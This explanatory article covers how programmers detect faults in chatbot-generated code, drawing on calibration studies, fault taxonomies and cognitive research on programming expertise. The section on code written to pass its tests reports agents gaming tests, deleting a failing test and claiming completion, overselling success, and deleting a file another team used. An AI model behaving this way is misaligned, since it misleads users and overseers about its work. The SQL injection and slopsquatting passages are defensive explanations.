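# How experienced programmers notice wrong code from chatbots, and what happens when non-experts accept it

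## Code smells, chatbots and why wrong code can look right

A code smell is a visible feature of a program's text that suggests a deeper problem but doesn't prove one. Programmers began using the phrase in the late 1990s about code that other people had written. Much of the code they now read comes from chatbots, which here means any assistant built on a large language model that writes code on request. Some chatbots answer in a single exchange. Others, called agents, also run and edit the code, and OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) describes them working alone for minutes or hours. Chatbot code usually runs and reads well, but it is sometimes wrong or far more complicated than the job required. Experienced programmers often report sensing this before they can identify the reason. Experiments do not all agree on how reliable that sense is.

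### The basic terms

Source code is the text that tells a computer what to do, such as `total = price * quantity`. Here is a slightly longer piece, in the language Python, which should find out whether a list contains the same number twice:

```python
def has_duplicate(numbers):
    """Return True if any number appears more than once."""
    for i in range(len(numbers) - 1):
        if numbers[i] == numbers[i + 1]:
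            return True
    return False
```

The second line is a note for human readers. The lines below it compare each number in the list with the next one. The code correctly returns True for 3, 3, 5, but it returns False for 3, 5, 3 because the two threes are not next to each other.

That is a fault, meaning anything in code that makes it do the wrong thing for its purpose, whether or not it still runs. Nobody can tell whether code is faulty without knowing its purpose, which has to come from outside the code. Programmers call a statement of that purpose a specification, and here it is "report whether any number appears more than once". If the specification also included a guarantee that the list is always in ascending order, equal numbers would always be next to each other and the same six lines would be correct.

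A test runs code on an input whose correct output is known in advance. For example, a test might give the function 3, 3, 5 and expect True, which the function returns. A counterexample is an input on which the code gives a wrong result, such as 3, 5, 3. In code review, a reviewer reads code written by another person or a machine and decides whether to accept, change or reject it. A reviewer might send this function back after noticing that the loop never compares the first number with the third. A reviewer who judges the function correct has made a false acceptance. If the reviewer checked it less because it came from an automated system, that is automation bias.

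Code that works can also be a bad answer. It can be over-engineered, meaning it has more structure, options or safeguards than the task needs, such as a duplicate checker with its own settings file.

### Two senses of "code smell"

The phrase "code smell" comes from WardsWiki, a site where programmers in the 1990s wrote and edited pages together about programming. The wiki's page on the term, *Code Smell*, credits the programmer Kent Beck, who seems to have used it first on a page called "OnceAndOnlyOnce". It reached a wider public through Martin Fowler's 1999 book *Refactoring*, which is about restructuring code without changing what it does. Fowler could explain how to make each change but had trouble explaining when to make it. He then found that Beck had started to describe when to refactor in terms of smells.

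In their chapter on smells, Fowler and Beck decline to give precise thresholds because "no set of metrics rivals informed human intuition". Instead they list smells, 24 of them in the second edition, including duplicated code, overlong functions and names that puzzle the reader. Another is "speculative generality", code written for needs that nobody has yet, which is close to what most programmers would call over-engineering. Comments are also on the list, which is relevant when a chatbot supplies a great many of them.

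Almost none of the smells on that list mean that a program gives wrong answers, so *Code smells, explained* (Bergmann, 2026) treats them as warning signs of poor quality, not as defects in themselves. The harm tends to come later, when somebody has to change the code. If the same calculation appears in five places, someone will eventually correct four of them and miss the fifth. A smell doesn't always need fixing. The wiki page notes that a good idiom may count as a smell because people often misuse it, and that a programmer who looks more closely may decide to leave the code alone.

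Programmers now also use the term more loosely, for a hunch that code is wrong. UCSB CS56's *Code Smells*, a page for a university programming course, says half in jest that the term has come to mean anything a reader dislikes, and argues for restoring some of its technical meaning. But a contributor to the wiki page, last edited in 2006, was already using it loosely, for a function that passes along the address of a temporary variable. If the receiving code keeps that address and uses it later, it will find whatever has since overwritten the variable. That would be an actual bug, but the visible lines don't show whether it happens.

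The two senses are somewhat connected in practice. The wiki page cites a study in which researchers scanned code for redundant operations, such as setting a variable to its own value. Some of these were errors themselves, and their presence in a file was also a good predictor of other errors there. From here on, "code smell" means both the design warning and the hunch. The wiki's contributors also describe experienced developers who get a "feel" for quality without working through a detailed argument. This is an example of tacit knowledge, which a person uses reliably but cannot fully put into words.

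Code smells presumably help reveal errors in human code partly because tired or inexperienced programmers tend to be careless in both their style and their reasoning. That link is much weaker in chatbot code because of how chatbots produce text.

### How a language model writes code

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. Given the request and everything written so far, it computes a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats until the program is complete. In the function above, once the line reads `if numbers[i] ==`, `numbers[i + 1]` is a likely continuation because many programs compare neighbouring items.

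Training sets those probabilities, broadly in three stages. First, developers run the model over a huge amount of text, including public code, and adjust it to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) points out that this optimises the prediction of tokens, whereas correctness depends on what the finished program does when it runs. Next, people compare pairs of answers, and developers adjust the model towards the answers those people prefer. This makes answers clearer and more useful, but it also rewards whatever looks good to a person who may not have run the code.

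The last stage of training does reward correctness, but only as far as tests check it. The model writes programs for tasks that come with tests, a machine runs the programs, and training strengthens whatever led to a pass. If the tests included 3, 3, 5 but not 3, 5, 3, the faulty function would get full reward.

In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026), researchers had an agent do office tasks by writing code against a company's business software. Technical mistakes, such as a wrong field name, produced an immediate error message, but breaches of company policy did not. The agent almost always reported success, even when its solution was poor or wrong. In one case, it wrote working code based on the invented premise that damaged LED boards belong in a fridge. The researchers suggest that training on passing tests teaches a model to equate code that runs with a finished task. This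 explanation is conjecture, but it fits the behaviour.

Fluent style, tidy comments and a sure tone are therefore little evidence that the code is right, because training favours them in correct and incorrect programs alike. Careful comments take a person effort, so a reader can reasonably treat them as a sign of care, but a model produces them with almost no effort. The comment in the example matches the specification exactly, but the code beneath it does something else.

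### How well confidence matches correctness

Rathnasuriya and Yang tested whether token probabilities from four open models could help identify wrong code. In their opening example, two programs for the same task received similar average confidence, although one compared every pair of elements and the other compared only adjacent ones, the same mistake as in the function above. They then tried 17 measures of uncertainty taken from the generated programs. Given one failing and one passing program, the best measure for each model and set of tasks ranked the failing one as riskier about 60 to 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The best measure varied from case to case. These models were small and far less capable than the leading chatbots, so the exact figures may not hold for those chatbots.

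Another approach is to ask the model how confident it is in its code. A model is well calibrated if 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) had three models write Python for 100 security-sensitive tasks and then estimate the chance that each program worked. Stated confidence exceeded the share of programs that passed the functional tests by more than 40 percentage points for Gemini 2.0 Flash, more than 55 for GPT-4o-mini and more than 75 for Qwen3-Coder-Next. The models' estimates of whether their code was secure were somewhat more accurate than their estimates of whether it worked.

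The most useful study here, *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), used stronger models and harder tasks. It drew 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where each task is to change existing software and the changes average 107 lines across about four files. A model wrote each change. A second copy of the same model then read the change, explored the surrounding code without running it, and estimated the probability that the change was correct.

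| Model | Average estimate of success | Actual success | Chance of rating a working change above a broken one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 55% |

The gap between the first two columns of figures depends partly on how hard the tasks were, and an estimate of 73% might have looked modest on easier ones. Difficulty does not excuse the more serious problem in the last column, where the estimates were nearly as high for broken changes as for working ones, so they gave users very little help in telling the two apart.

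Reading the code sometimes made a model's estimate of success less accurate. In a task on the web browser qutebrowser, a copy of the model that had seen only the request estimated a 45% chance of success and identified the main risk as not knowing the exact name of a setting in the underlying browser engine. A copy that read the finished change judged its logic sound and estimated 82%, but the change failed. Across all three models, estimates made before any code existed separated success from failure slightly better than estimates made afterwards, though with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance.

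Kaddour and colleagues also told the reviewing copy to look for bugs instead of asking it whether the change was correct. The share of failing changes that still got an estimate of 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates about equally for good and bad changes. The other two models lowered theirs more for bad changes, though this difference could again be due to chance.

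### What chatbots can do in late 2026

Willison (2026), a programmer who writes regularly about these tools, felt that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 marked an inflection point, after which chatbots could solve much harder coding problems. The problems described above do not mean that chatbots mostly fail. But models close to these two judged their own work badly in the study above, so writing code well and knowing when it is wrong are evidently separate abilities.

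More recent figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, which measures how the company's own researchers use coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves a model to its users. OpenAI cautions that part of the rise may come from researchers changing which tasks they hand over. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), researchers whom OpenAI interviewed still complained of "AI slop".

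An outside benchmark found similar results. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Pigott (2026) asked seven leading models to make 100 changes to large, unfamiliar programs. The changes were selected because current models found them difficult. The typical request was 148 words long, and the typical reference solution changed 471 lines. With partial credit, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%. On 80 of the tasks, no model earned full credit on all five of its attempts. Short, self-contained problems are much easier. Even one of the small models that Rathnasuriya and Yang tested solved 78% of a standard set on the first try.

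### Who has to judge the code

People who get the same answer from a chatbot differ widely in their ability to check it. Here, an expert is someone with years of professional programming experience, a novice is still learning and can follow only some of the code, and a non-programmer cannot read code at all.

Any of them may practise vibe coding, which means making software by prompting a chatbot and judging the result mainly by running it, with little or no reading of the code. An expert chooses to work this way, which is often sensible for a throwaway script, and can still read the code if something seems off. A non-programmer working alone can judge the program only by its behaviour and by what the chatbot says about it. Someone who asks for a duplicate checker, tries it on 4, 4, 9 and sees the right answer has no particular reason to try 4, 9, 4.

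## The faults to look for in a chatbot's code

A reader could spot the fault in the duplicate checker because its comment described one job and its loop did another. Some faults stop the program with an error message, so anyone who runs the code finds out. Others show up as an odd line, which a practised reader may notice, or as a missing line. The hardest faults to catch are in code that reads well and is wrong only because it doesn't do what the user asked for.

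### Code that fails at once

```python
def days_left(deadline):
    return (deadline - date.today()).days
```

The name `date` is undefined in Python unless the file also contains the line `from datetime import date`. Without that line, the program stops the first time anything calls this function. This is a runtime error, meaning one that happens while the program is running. In languages such as Java and C++, a compiler first translates the source code into a form the machine can run, and it would report the missing line as a compile error before the program started.

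In *Unreliable in Practice?*, Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) analysed 86,726 generated programs that had failed, 52,669 at compile time and 34,057 at runtime. Seven models wrote them in C++, Java, C and Rust, as answers to 1,651 programming-contest problems. One of the models, GPT-4.1-mini, then sorted the errors by cause. On a sample that two experts had labelled by hand, its labels matched theirs exactly 81 to 91% of the time, depending on the language and type of error.

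Most of the mistakes were elementary. Missing imports, like the one above, made up 57% of the compile errors in C++. Mismatched types, such as using an ordinary number where the code needs a big-number object, made up 43% of those in both Java and Rust. The most common runtime error overall was reading outside the bounds of a list, which accounted for 60% of the runtime errors in C++.

These are shares of errors, not of programs, and the study doesn't include the newest models. Better models make fewer such mistakes. On the same problems, the newer gpt-oss:120b made 102 compile errors in C++, while the older Qwen2.5:14b made 2,486. Agents also run their own code, so they often get the error message before the user does.

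A program can still be wrong after its error message disappears. When models retried after receiving the error message, 54 to 84% of compile errors, depending on the type, disappeared while the program still failed its tests. Only 5 to 15% of the attempts produced a program that passed. For most types of runtime error, roughly a fifth to a third of the retries ran to the end but gave a wrong answer. An agent that retries until the errors stop can therefore leave its user with a fault that is harder to notice than the original.

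Nogueira and colleagues left out programs that ran but gave wrong outputs or took too long, because neither fault comes with an error message that identifies the cause. This affects how to read their figures, since the same mistake can cause an error in one language but not in another. If a calculation produces a number too large for the space reserved for it, Rust's default checks during development stop the program. Such overflows made up 44% of the Rust runtime errors. In C, C++ and Java, the program usually keeps running with a wrong number.

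### Invented functions and packages

```python
table = pandas.read_csv("orders.csv")
table = table.remove_duplicates()
```

Pandas, a popular Python library for working with tables, has a function called `drop_duplicates` but none called `remove_duplicates`. Because the second name sounds plausible, a reader who doesn't know the library has no reason to object to it, but a line that calls it fails as soon as it runs. *Code Quality of Open-Source LLM* (Dong, 2025), a master's thesis on three open models, gives a similar example in which a model called a nonexistent function, `random_seed`. In another example, a model defined `PEOPLE_COUNT` and later wrote `PEOPEN_COUNT`, which a careful reader could catch without knowing any library.

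Invented packages are more dangerous. A package is a bundle of code published for others to use. Python programmers usually install packages from a public registry called PyPI by typing `pip install` and the package's name. JavaScript programmers use a similar registry called npm. If a chatbot invents a package, the installation fails and little harm is done, unless somebody has since registered the name.

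Attackers can do this deliberately, which security researchers call slopsquatting. An attacker asks popular chatbots many programming questions, collects the package names that don't exist, and publishes malicious code under some of them. Anyone with an email address can publish, and neither registry reviews first uploads. When a programmer later asks a similar question and gets the same invented name, the installation now succeeds and the attacker's code runs on the programmer's computer. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) estimates that collecting names on that study's scale would cost about $1,160.

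In the main early study, published at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, Spracklen and colleagues generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models. On average, 5.2% of the package references from commercial models were invented, compared with 21.7% from open ones. *PackMonitor* (2026), a paper on preventing invented package references, gives the study's overall rate as 19.7%, with 205,474 distinct invented names.

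Churilov put the same questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, and checked the package names against the live registries that November. Between 3.6 and 5.0% of package mentions were of packages that didn't exist, and 2.2 to 3.4% of answers contained at least one such mention. The one open model did about as well as the others, and none did better than the best model of 2024. The study didn't cover agents that can look packages up, which might avoid many of these mistakes.

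All five models invented 104 names in common, so one malicious package could reach users of several chatbots. More than half of those names differed from a real package's name by one character. Attacks seem rare so far. People registered 25 of 2,282 invented names within about six months, and at least one of the new packages contained malware. Some of the others may belong to researchers who reserved the names to protect people. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had been used for malware before the registries removed it.

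Checking that a package exists is not enough, because it may be the wrong package. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, built a detector for suspicious package names in code from models that run on a user's own computer. Half of the names it flagged were already on PyPI as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. One was `tabula`. A correct program that extracts tables from PDFs may contain the line `import tabula`, but the package it needs is called `tabula-py`. Someone who guesses the package name from that line will install the wrong package.

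### Code that does a different job

```python
def average_rating(products):
    """Return the average rating across all reviews."""
    return sum(p.rating for p in products) / len(products)
```

Suppose `p.rating` is the average rating of one product. The function then averages those averages, so a product with two reviews counts as much as one with two thousand. It runs without an error message and returns a believable number, which would be correct if the user had asked for the rating of a typical product.

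The last line looks wrong only when a reader compares it with the request and notices that it never uses the number of reviews. Sometimes the right answer depends on a trade convention that the request doesn't mention, such as whether a particular loan counts 360 or 365 days in a year.

There is no good estimate of how often chatbots misunderstand the job they are given. Nogueira and colleagues excluded this type of mistake. A failed test doesn't show whether the model misunderstood the job or forgot a case, so the failure rates in the study by Kaddour and colleagues don't show how many of the changes did the wrong job. Tests can also miss a misunderstanding if whoever wrote them shared it.

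### Missing cases

```python
ways = [1] * (n + 1)
for i in range(1, n + 1):
    ways[i] = ways[i - 1] + ways[i - 2]
```

This code is supposed to count the ways to climb `n` stairs, taking one or two at a time. A person can reach a stair from one or two stairs below it, so the code adds the counts for those two stairs. But the first stair has nothing two places below it. For that stair, `i - 2` is −1, and in Python position −1 is the last item in the list, so the code adds an unrelated number. For three stairs, it gets 5 instead of 3. Nogueira and colleagues show nearly the same mistake in a Java program, where it caused a crash.

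Sometimes the clue is visible in the code, such as a loop that starts at 1 when a line inside it reads the item two places back. More often the code lacks something, such as a line to handle an empty list or a missing file.

Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, compared 787,562 human-written functions with versions that models wrote from the same descriptions. In Python, the human functions averaged 12.8 lines and the generated ones 6.6. In C, the averages were 26.4 and 11.4. The human code also had more branches, the points where a program chooses between paths. The researchers conclude that the models systematically left out things like error handling and input checks.

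That is plausible, but the models had only a short description and the function's opening line, while the human authors knew the whole project. The models were also old or small, and included GPT-3.5 Turbo. The comparison is better evidence of what happens when a user makes a brief request than of how well a current chatbot can handle unusual cases when it has information about them.

One easy clue to look for from this study is an input that the function accepts but never uses. Across the same 285,249 Python tasks, an automatic checker found about 27,000 unused inputs in the human code, 33,000 in GPT-3.5 Turbo's and 213,000 in Qwen2.5-Coder's. An unused input can be harmless, because another part of the program may require the function to accept it. But if a function for saving a file accepts an `overwrite` option and never uses it, part of the function is probably missing.

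### Security holes

```python
query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
database.execute(query)
```

A chatbot may write code that looks up a user by putting whatever a visitor types straight into a database command. If the visitor types `' OR '1'='1` instead of a name, the database treats part of that text as an instruction and returns every user. People who have learned this pattern spot it quickly, but running the code on ordinary names won't reveal it.

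The best figure for a fairly recent model comes from Improta and colleagues, who gave Claude Opus 4.8 a total of 600 tasks from a set they had chosen for being especially prone to problems. Automatic checkers found possible security weaknesses in about a third of its answers and other defects in about two thirds. Not every warning is a real weakness, and the tasks were unusually hard, so the rate for everyday requests may well be lower.

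Human code is not always safer than a chatbot's. In the main comparison, the older models' code had more security warnings than human code in Python and Java, and more severe ones. In C, however, human code had more of the serious warnings about misuse of memory. How much a security flaw matters also depends on where the code is used, and it may not matter at all in a script that never leaves one laptop.

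### Over-engineering and hidden errors

```python
class GreetingFactory:
    def create(self, style="default"):
        return Greeting(style)
```

If the program only prints "Hello", this class is unnecessary, and so is the `Greeting` class it depends on. In a program with a dozen kinds of greeting, it might be reasonable. A reader can easily see the extra structure but needs to know what the program is for to judge whether it is excessive.

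Unnecessary safeguards can do more direct harm:

```python
total = 0
with suppress(Exception):
    total = float(price) * quantity
```

Here `suppress(Exception)` makes Python skip the calculation if anything goes wrong. If somebody enters a price with a comma, such as `12,50`, the total stays at 0 and no message appears. The extra code looks careful, but it hides an error that would otherwise have been obvious. The clue is a handler that catches every error without reporting it.

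Studies of individual functions and files give only limited support to programmers' common complaint that chatbots write bloated code. Improta and colleagues found that generated functions were shorter and simpler than human ones. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) compared human code with similar code that was probably generated and that developers had accepted into real projects. The two had similar structure, but the generated code had more comments and other files reused it less.

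Dong found at least one smell in 52 to 78% of generated programs, but the generated programs averaged 1.77 smells, compared with 4.27 for the human solutions. The human smells were mostly matters of style, whereas the generated code often had structural errors such as undefined variables. *AI builds, We Analyze* (2026) looked at build files, which contain the instructions for assembling a program. Of 945 such files that agents had changed, 824 had no smells before or after the change, 66 gained a total of 364 new smells, and 31 improved.

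The evidence from whole projects is less favourable. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on generated code, describes a study of GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chatbot. Development sped up a lot at first, but the gain faded. Code complexity and the number of warnings from automatic checkers also rose, and those increases lasted. The review also cites an analysis by the company GitClear, which found that the share of copied and pasted code was rising while the share of moved and reorganised code was falling.

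These results may be compatible. A chatbot that writes a new function for every request, without checking for an existing one, may write reasonable functions and still leave a project with five versions of the same calculation. A reader who sees only the latest answer can't notice the duplication.

But none of these studies measures over-engineering directly. An automatic checker can count branches and unused variables, but judging whether a class is needed requires knowing what the program is for. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (2026), another review, notes that researchers usually judge maintainability by code smells and coding standards, and rarely by how much work later changes took.

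Asking a chatbot to keep improving its code can make the code worse. When Dong had models criticise and rewrite their own programs, the programs got longer and had more code smells (signs of poor design). One model used undefined constants such as `SPEC_VERSION_V1` to make its code look more modular. Simple instructions about quality worked better, reducing smells by 7 to 15%.

### Code written to pass its tests

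```python
def has_duplicate(numbers):
    return numbers == [3, 3, 5]
```

If the only tests are 3, 3, 5 and 1, 2, 3, this function passes both but is useless for almost any other input. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means satisfying the measure of success without doing the task. One sign is that a value from the tests appears in the program, which is easy to see in two lines of code but much harder in a change of several hundred. An agent may also delete or weaken a test. The finished program may then look fine, but the list of changes will show what happened to the test.

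*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to convert a set of tests to a new format. It deleted a test it couldn't get to work, then reported the conversion as complete, with a green tick. Zhang's team at Transluce, an AI research organisation, used a language model to search real coding sessions for similar cases. They found severe overselling of success in 1.8% of about 4,800 public sessions and 0.1% of about 3,600 of Transluce's own.

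The most current comparison of models is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat across 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives further results from the same test, including 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

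Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, but its error range is 1.2 to 7.8%, so small differences between models don't mean much. The scenarios also go beyond writing code. In one, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file another team was still using.

Cheating also depends heavily on the situation. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that then saw a teammate get away with cheating, 94% cheated. A model that rarely cheats on a general test may therefore still cheat often on a task where work only has to pass the visible tests.

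### Where each fault shows

| Fault | Trace on the page | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Compile or runtime error | Missing import, undefined or misspelt name | Running, and often reading |
| Invented function | A plausible name | Running, or knowing the library |
| Invented package | A plausible name in an install command | Running, if nobody has registered the name; otherwise, knowing the genuine package |
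| Code that does a different job | None without the request | Reading it against the request, or running it on an input with a known answer; sometimes knowledge of the trade |
| Missing case | A missing check, an unused input, a position outside the list | Reading, or running it on the unusual input |
| Security hole | Often outside text inside a command | Reading with some knowledge of security; ordinary runs don't help |
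| Over-engineering | Extra classes, options or copies | Reading it with the purpose and the rest of the project in mind |
| Hidden error | A handler that catches everything and reports nothing | Reading, or running it on bad input and checking the result |
| Code written to pass its tests | Test values in the program, deleted or weakened tests | Reading the code and the list of changes, or running it on new inputs |

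## How an expert notices a fault before being able to name it

An experienced programmer may stop at a line of code and feel that it is wrong some time before working out why. The usual explanation is that years of practice leave people with a large store of familiar patterns, and a line stands out when it breaks one of them. The following code should calculate the average of a list of rainfall readings:

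```python
total = 0
count = 0
for reading in readings:
    total = total + count
    count = count + 1
average = total / count
```

The code runs without an error message, but it gives an average of 2 for any five readings because the fourth line adds `count` to the total instead of `reading`.

Anyone who can follow a loop can find this mistake by working through the code on paper, but an expert often doesn't need to. The first three lines start a common piece of code, which adds up a list and counts its items, so the expert already expects a line that adds the current reading. The expert notices that the actual line looks odd, and then compares the names to find out why.

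Researchers call a stock pattern like this a programming plan. Most of the evidence that programmers store and use plans comes from the 1980s. It is good evidence about how people understand code, but weaker evidence about how well they catch faults.

### Chess boards and program listings

The idea began with research on chess. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, showed positions from real games to a master, a good amateur and a beginner. Each player looked at a board for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory. On boards with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real games.

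Chase and Simon concluded that a chess master sees groups of related pieces, which they called chunks, and doesn't simply have a better memory. If a person can hold only about five things in mind at once, but each is a group of four or five pieces, they can rebuild most of a board.

The master said afterwards that some of the positions had looked "unreasonable", and that it had been hard to get the "sense" of a board when the players were halfway through exchanging pieces. Years of practice had evidently taught the master what to expect of a normal position. This reaction is closer to noticing a code smell than the memory scores are.

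The study had only three players, although it repeated earlier results by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot. Its finding about random boards was also too strong. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) showed that strong players keep some advantage even on random boards, but a much smaller one, presumably because a few familiar groups of pieces turn up by chance.

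Other researchers repeated the experiment with programmers, using meaningful and scrambled programs in place of chess boards. *Learning to Program = Learning to Construct Mechanisms and Explanations* (Soloway, 1986) reports that the results were similar.

In *Mental Representations of Programs by Novices and Experts*, Fix, Wiedenbeck and Scholtz (1993) tested how well people understood a program more directly than a memory test does. They gave a 135-line program to 20 professional programmers, with a median of seven years' experience, and 20 students who had just finished a first course. Everyone studied the program for 15 minutes, handed it back and answered questions about it.

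| Task | Experts' average | Novices' average |
|---|---|---|
| Say what very simple patterns do, such as adding one to a counter | 4.0 out of 4 | 3.7 out of 4 |
| Say what more complex patterns do, such as searching for the largest value | 3.7 out of 4 | 1.7 out of 4 |
| Describe the main goals of the whole program | 6.2 out of 7 | 5.5 out of 7 |
| Describe what two particular procedures achieve | 5.2 out of 7 | 2.8 out of 7 |

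Novices and experts differed significantly only on the complex patterns and the two procedures. The novices understood the program's purpose nearly as well as the experts, but they had much more trouble saying what a given part contributed to it. This matters for noticing faults because a line can look wrong only to someone who has an idea of what it should do.

### Plans and the conventions for using them

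The best-known account of what expert programmers know is *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge*, in which Soloway and Ehrlich (1984) proposed two kinds of knowledge. Programming plans are general fragments of code for common jobs, and rules of programming discourse are the conventions programmers follow when they combine plans into a program.

Soloway's own example is a program that calculates an average. It needs one plan for keeping a running total and another for counting, and the programmer has to merge them into a single loop because the program goes through the data only once. An expert also knows to check that the count is above zero before dividing by it, since dividing by zero stops the program. The rainfall code above has no such check, so it would fail on an empty list. The idea of a plan helps explain how a reader can notice a missing line, because the reader expects a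 check before the division and doesn't find one.

Merging plans is a common source of faults in its own right. Soloway shows a student's program, here in Python, that should ask again whenever the user types a negative amount of rain and stop when the user types 99999:

```python
rainfall = read_number()
while rainfall < 0:
    rainfall = read_number()
while rainfall != 99999:
    total = total + rainfall
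    count = count + 1
    rainfall = read_number()
```

Both loops are good plans on their own, but the check for negative numbers comes before the main loop, so it applies only to the first reading. Any later negative number is added to the total. A reader who recognises each loop separately may accept the code. To see the fault, the reader also has to know that input should be checked wherever the program reads it.

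The rules of discourse are more like the unspoken rules of conversation. One is that a variable's name should reflect its job. A loop that finds the smallest number in a list works just as well if its author calls the result `max`, but most experienced readers will pause at the name. Other rules are that a program shouldn't contain code it never uses or test for a condition that can't occur. Code that breaks these rules can still be correct, but it surprises readers because they assume the author had a reason for every line.

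Much of this knowledge is tacit, and Soloway observes that experts often credit "intuition, gut feel" for their ideas. So researchers can't learn much by asking programmers whether they use a running-total plan. They have to design a task in which people with the plan will behave differently from people without it.

### The square-root experiment

Soloway and Ehrlich (1982), in *Tacit Programming Knowledge*, did this by removing a line from a short program and asking programmers to fill it in. They didn't say what the program was for. The original was in an older language, Pascal, but in Python it would look roughly like this:

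```python
for i in range(10):
    ______________
    if n < 0:
        n = -n
    print(sqrt(n))
```

The missing line has to give `n` a value. It could read a new number from the user or calculate one, for example with `n = n + 1`. The two lines below the gap turn any negative number into a positive one, because the square-root function doesn't accept negative numbers. If the program only counted upwards from zero, `n` would never be negative and those two lines would be pointless. Programmers don't normally write pointless lines, so the number probably comes from the user.

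A second version was identical except for one extra line before the loop, `n = 0`. When a program sets a variable to 0 before a loop, as the rainfall code does with `count`, the loop usually calculates each new value from the old one. If the program is about to read a number into `n`, there is no reason to set it to 0 first. The extra line therefore suggests a calculation, while the guard still suggests reading a number.

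Of the 45 novices who saw this conflicting version, 30 chose to read a number, a significantly smaller share than on the version without the conflict. More advanced programmers chose to read a number about equally often on both versions, but the conflict affected their timing. They were faster than the novices on the version without the conflict and significantly slower than the novices on the conflicting one, while the novices took about the same time on both.

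Soloway and Ehrlich argue that novices had learned how a starting value relates to later changes but had much less experience with guards. Many followed the clue they knew best and had little reason to hesitate. The advanced programmers had strong expectations from both clues and had to choose between them. They generally followed the guard, because protecting a program from bad input usually matters more than an unnecessary starting value.

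This hesitation is probably the closest these experiments come to recording a code smell. The extra `n = 0` is harmless. If the missing line reads a number, the program works, so the advanced programmers slowed down for something odd rather than for a fault. The delay is only indirect evidence of a hunch, because the researchers measured time and didn't report whether anyone felt that something was wrong. The advanced programmers also may not have been very advanced, since the same laboratory used that label in a related experiment the following year for students who had finished at least two semesters of programming.

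That experiment, by Soloway, Ehrlich and Gold (1983), in *Reading a Program Is Like Reading a Story (Well, Almost)*, shows a less helpful side of plans. The task was again to fill in a missing line, this time in a program that averages numbers until the user types 99999. One version used the standard method, which leaves the 99999 out of the total. The other looked roughly like this:

```python
total = -99999
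______________
while True:
    number = read_number()
    total = total + number
    count = count + 1
    if number == 99999:
        break
average = total / count
```

This loop adds the final 99999 to the total and counts it as a reading before it stops. To compensate, the program starts the total at −99999 and has to start the count at −1. In the standard version, the count starts at 0.

On the standard version, 37 of 47 people answered correctly, compared with 3 of 44 on the odd one. Those three took about four minutes on average, while the people who got it wrong took less than two and a half. Three people are too few to conclude much from the times, but the difference in accuracy is large. Simple measures of complexity would not predict it, because the odd version is shorter.

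Most of the 41 people who got it wrong presumably wrote `count = 0`, because counts normally start at zero. They could see that the total started at −99999, which was a very clear warning. Their familiarity with plans may have made that line look strange, but it also led them to a ready answer that was wrong.

### What comes early and what comes late

Davies (1992), in *Knowledge restructuring and the development of expertise in computer programming*, returned to the square-root program with a wider range of people. The participants were 15 novices with about two months of Pascal, 15 intermediate students who had finished a nine-month course, and 15 experts who taught the language or used it at work. Each person read incomplete programs and ranked three possible completions for each from best to worst. One completion followed a plan or a rule of discourse, and the other two broke it.

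Novices showed no preference for completions that followed a plan. Intermediates and experts preferred them to about the same extent, but experts decided faster. When the choice depended on rules of discourse, experts chose the conventional completion more often than either other group, and again decided faster.

Programmers therefore seem to learn plans fairly early, perhaps within a year of study. They continue to get faster and to develop a sense of when and how each plan is normally used. This fits the idea of a quick hunch better than the theory that experts simply know more patterns.

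However, Davies's task measured a preference for conventional code, not an ability to find faults. One of the two bad completions for the square-root program contained the harmless `n = 0`. The other contained `if n > 0: n = -n`, which makes every positive number negative and breaks the program. Davies counted both as violations of the same plan. An expert who ranked both below the conventional version had noticed that they were unusual, but didn't need to work out which one would fail.

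### How quickly a mismatch registers

A more recent method is to record brain activity while people read. In *Computer programmers show distinct, expertise-dependent brain responses to violations in form*, Kuo and Prat (2024) showed 45 programmers lines of Python, one piece at a time. Some lines broke Python's rules, while others followed them but combined names whose everyday meanings didn't belong together.

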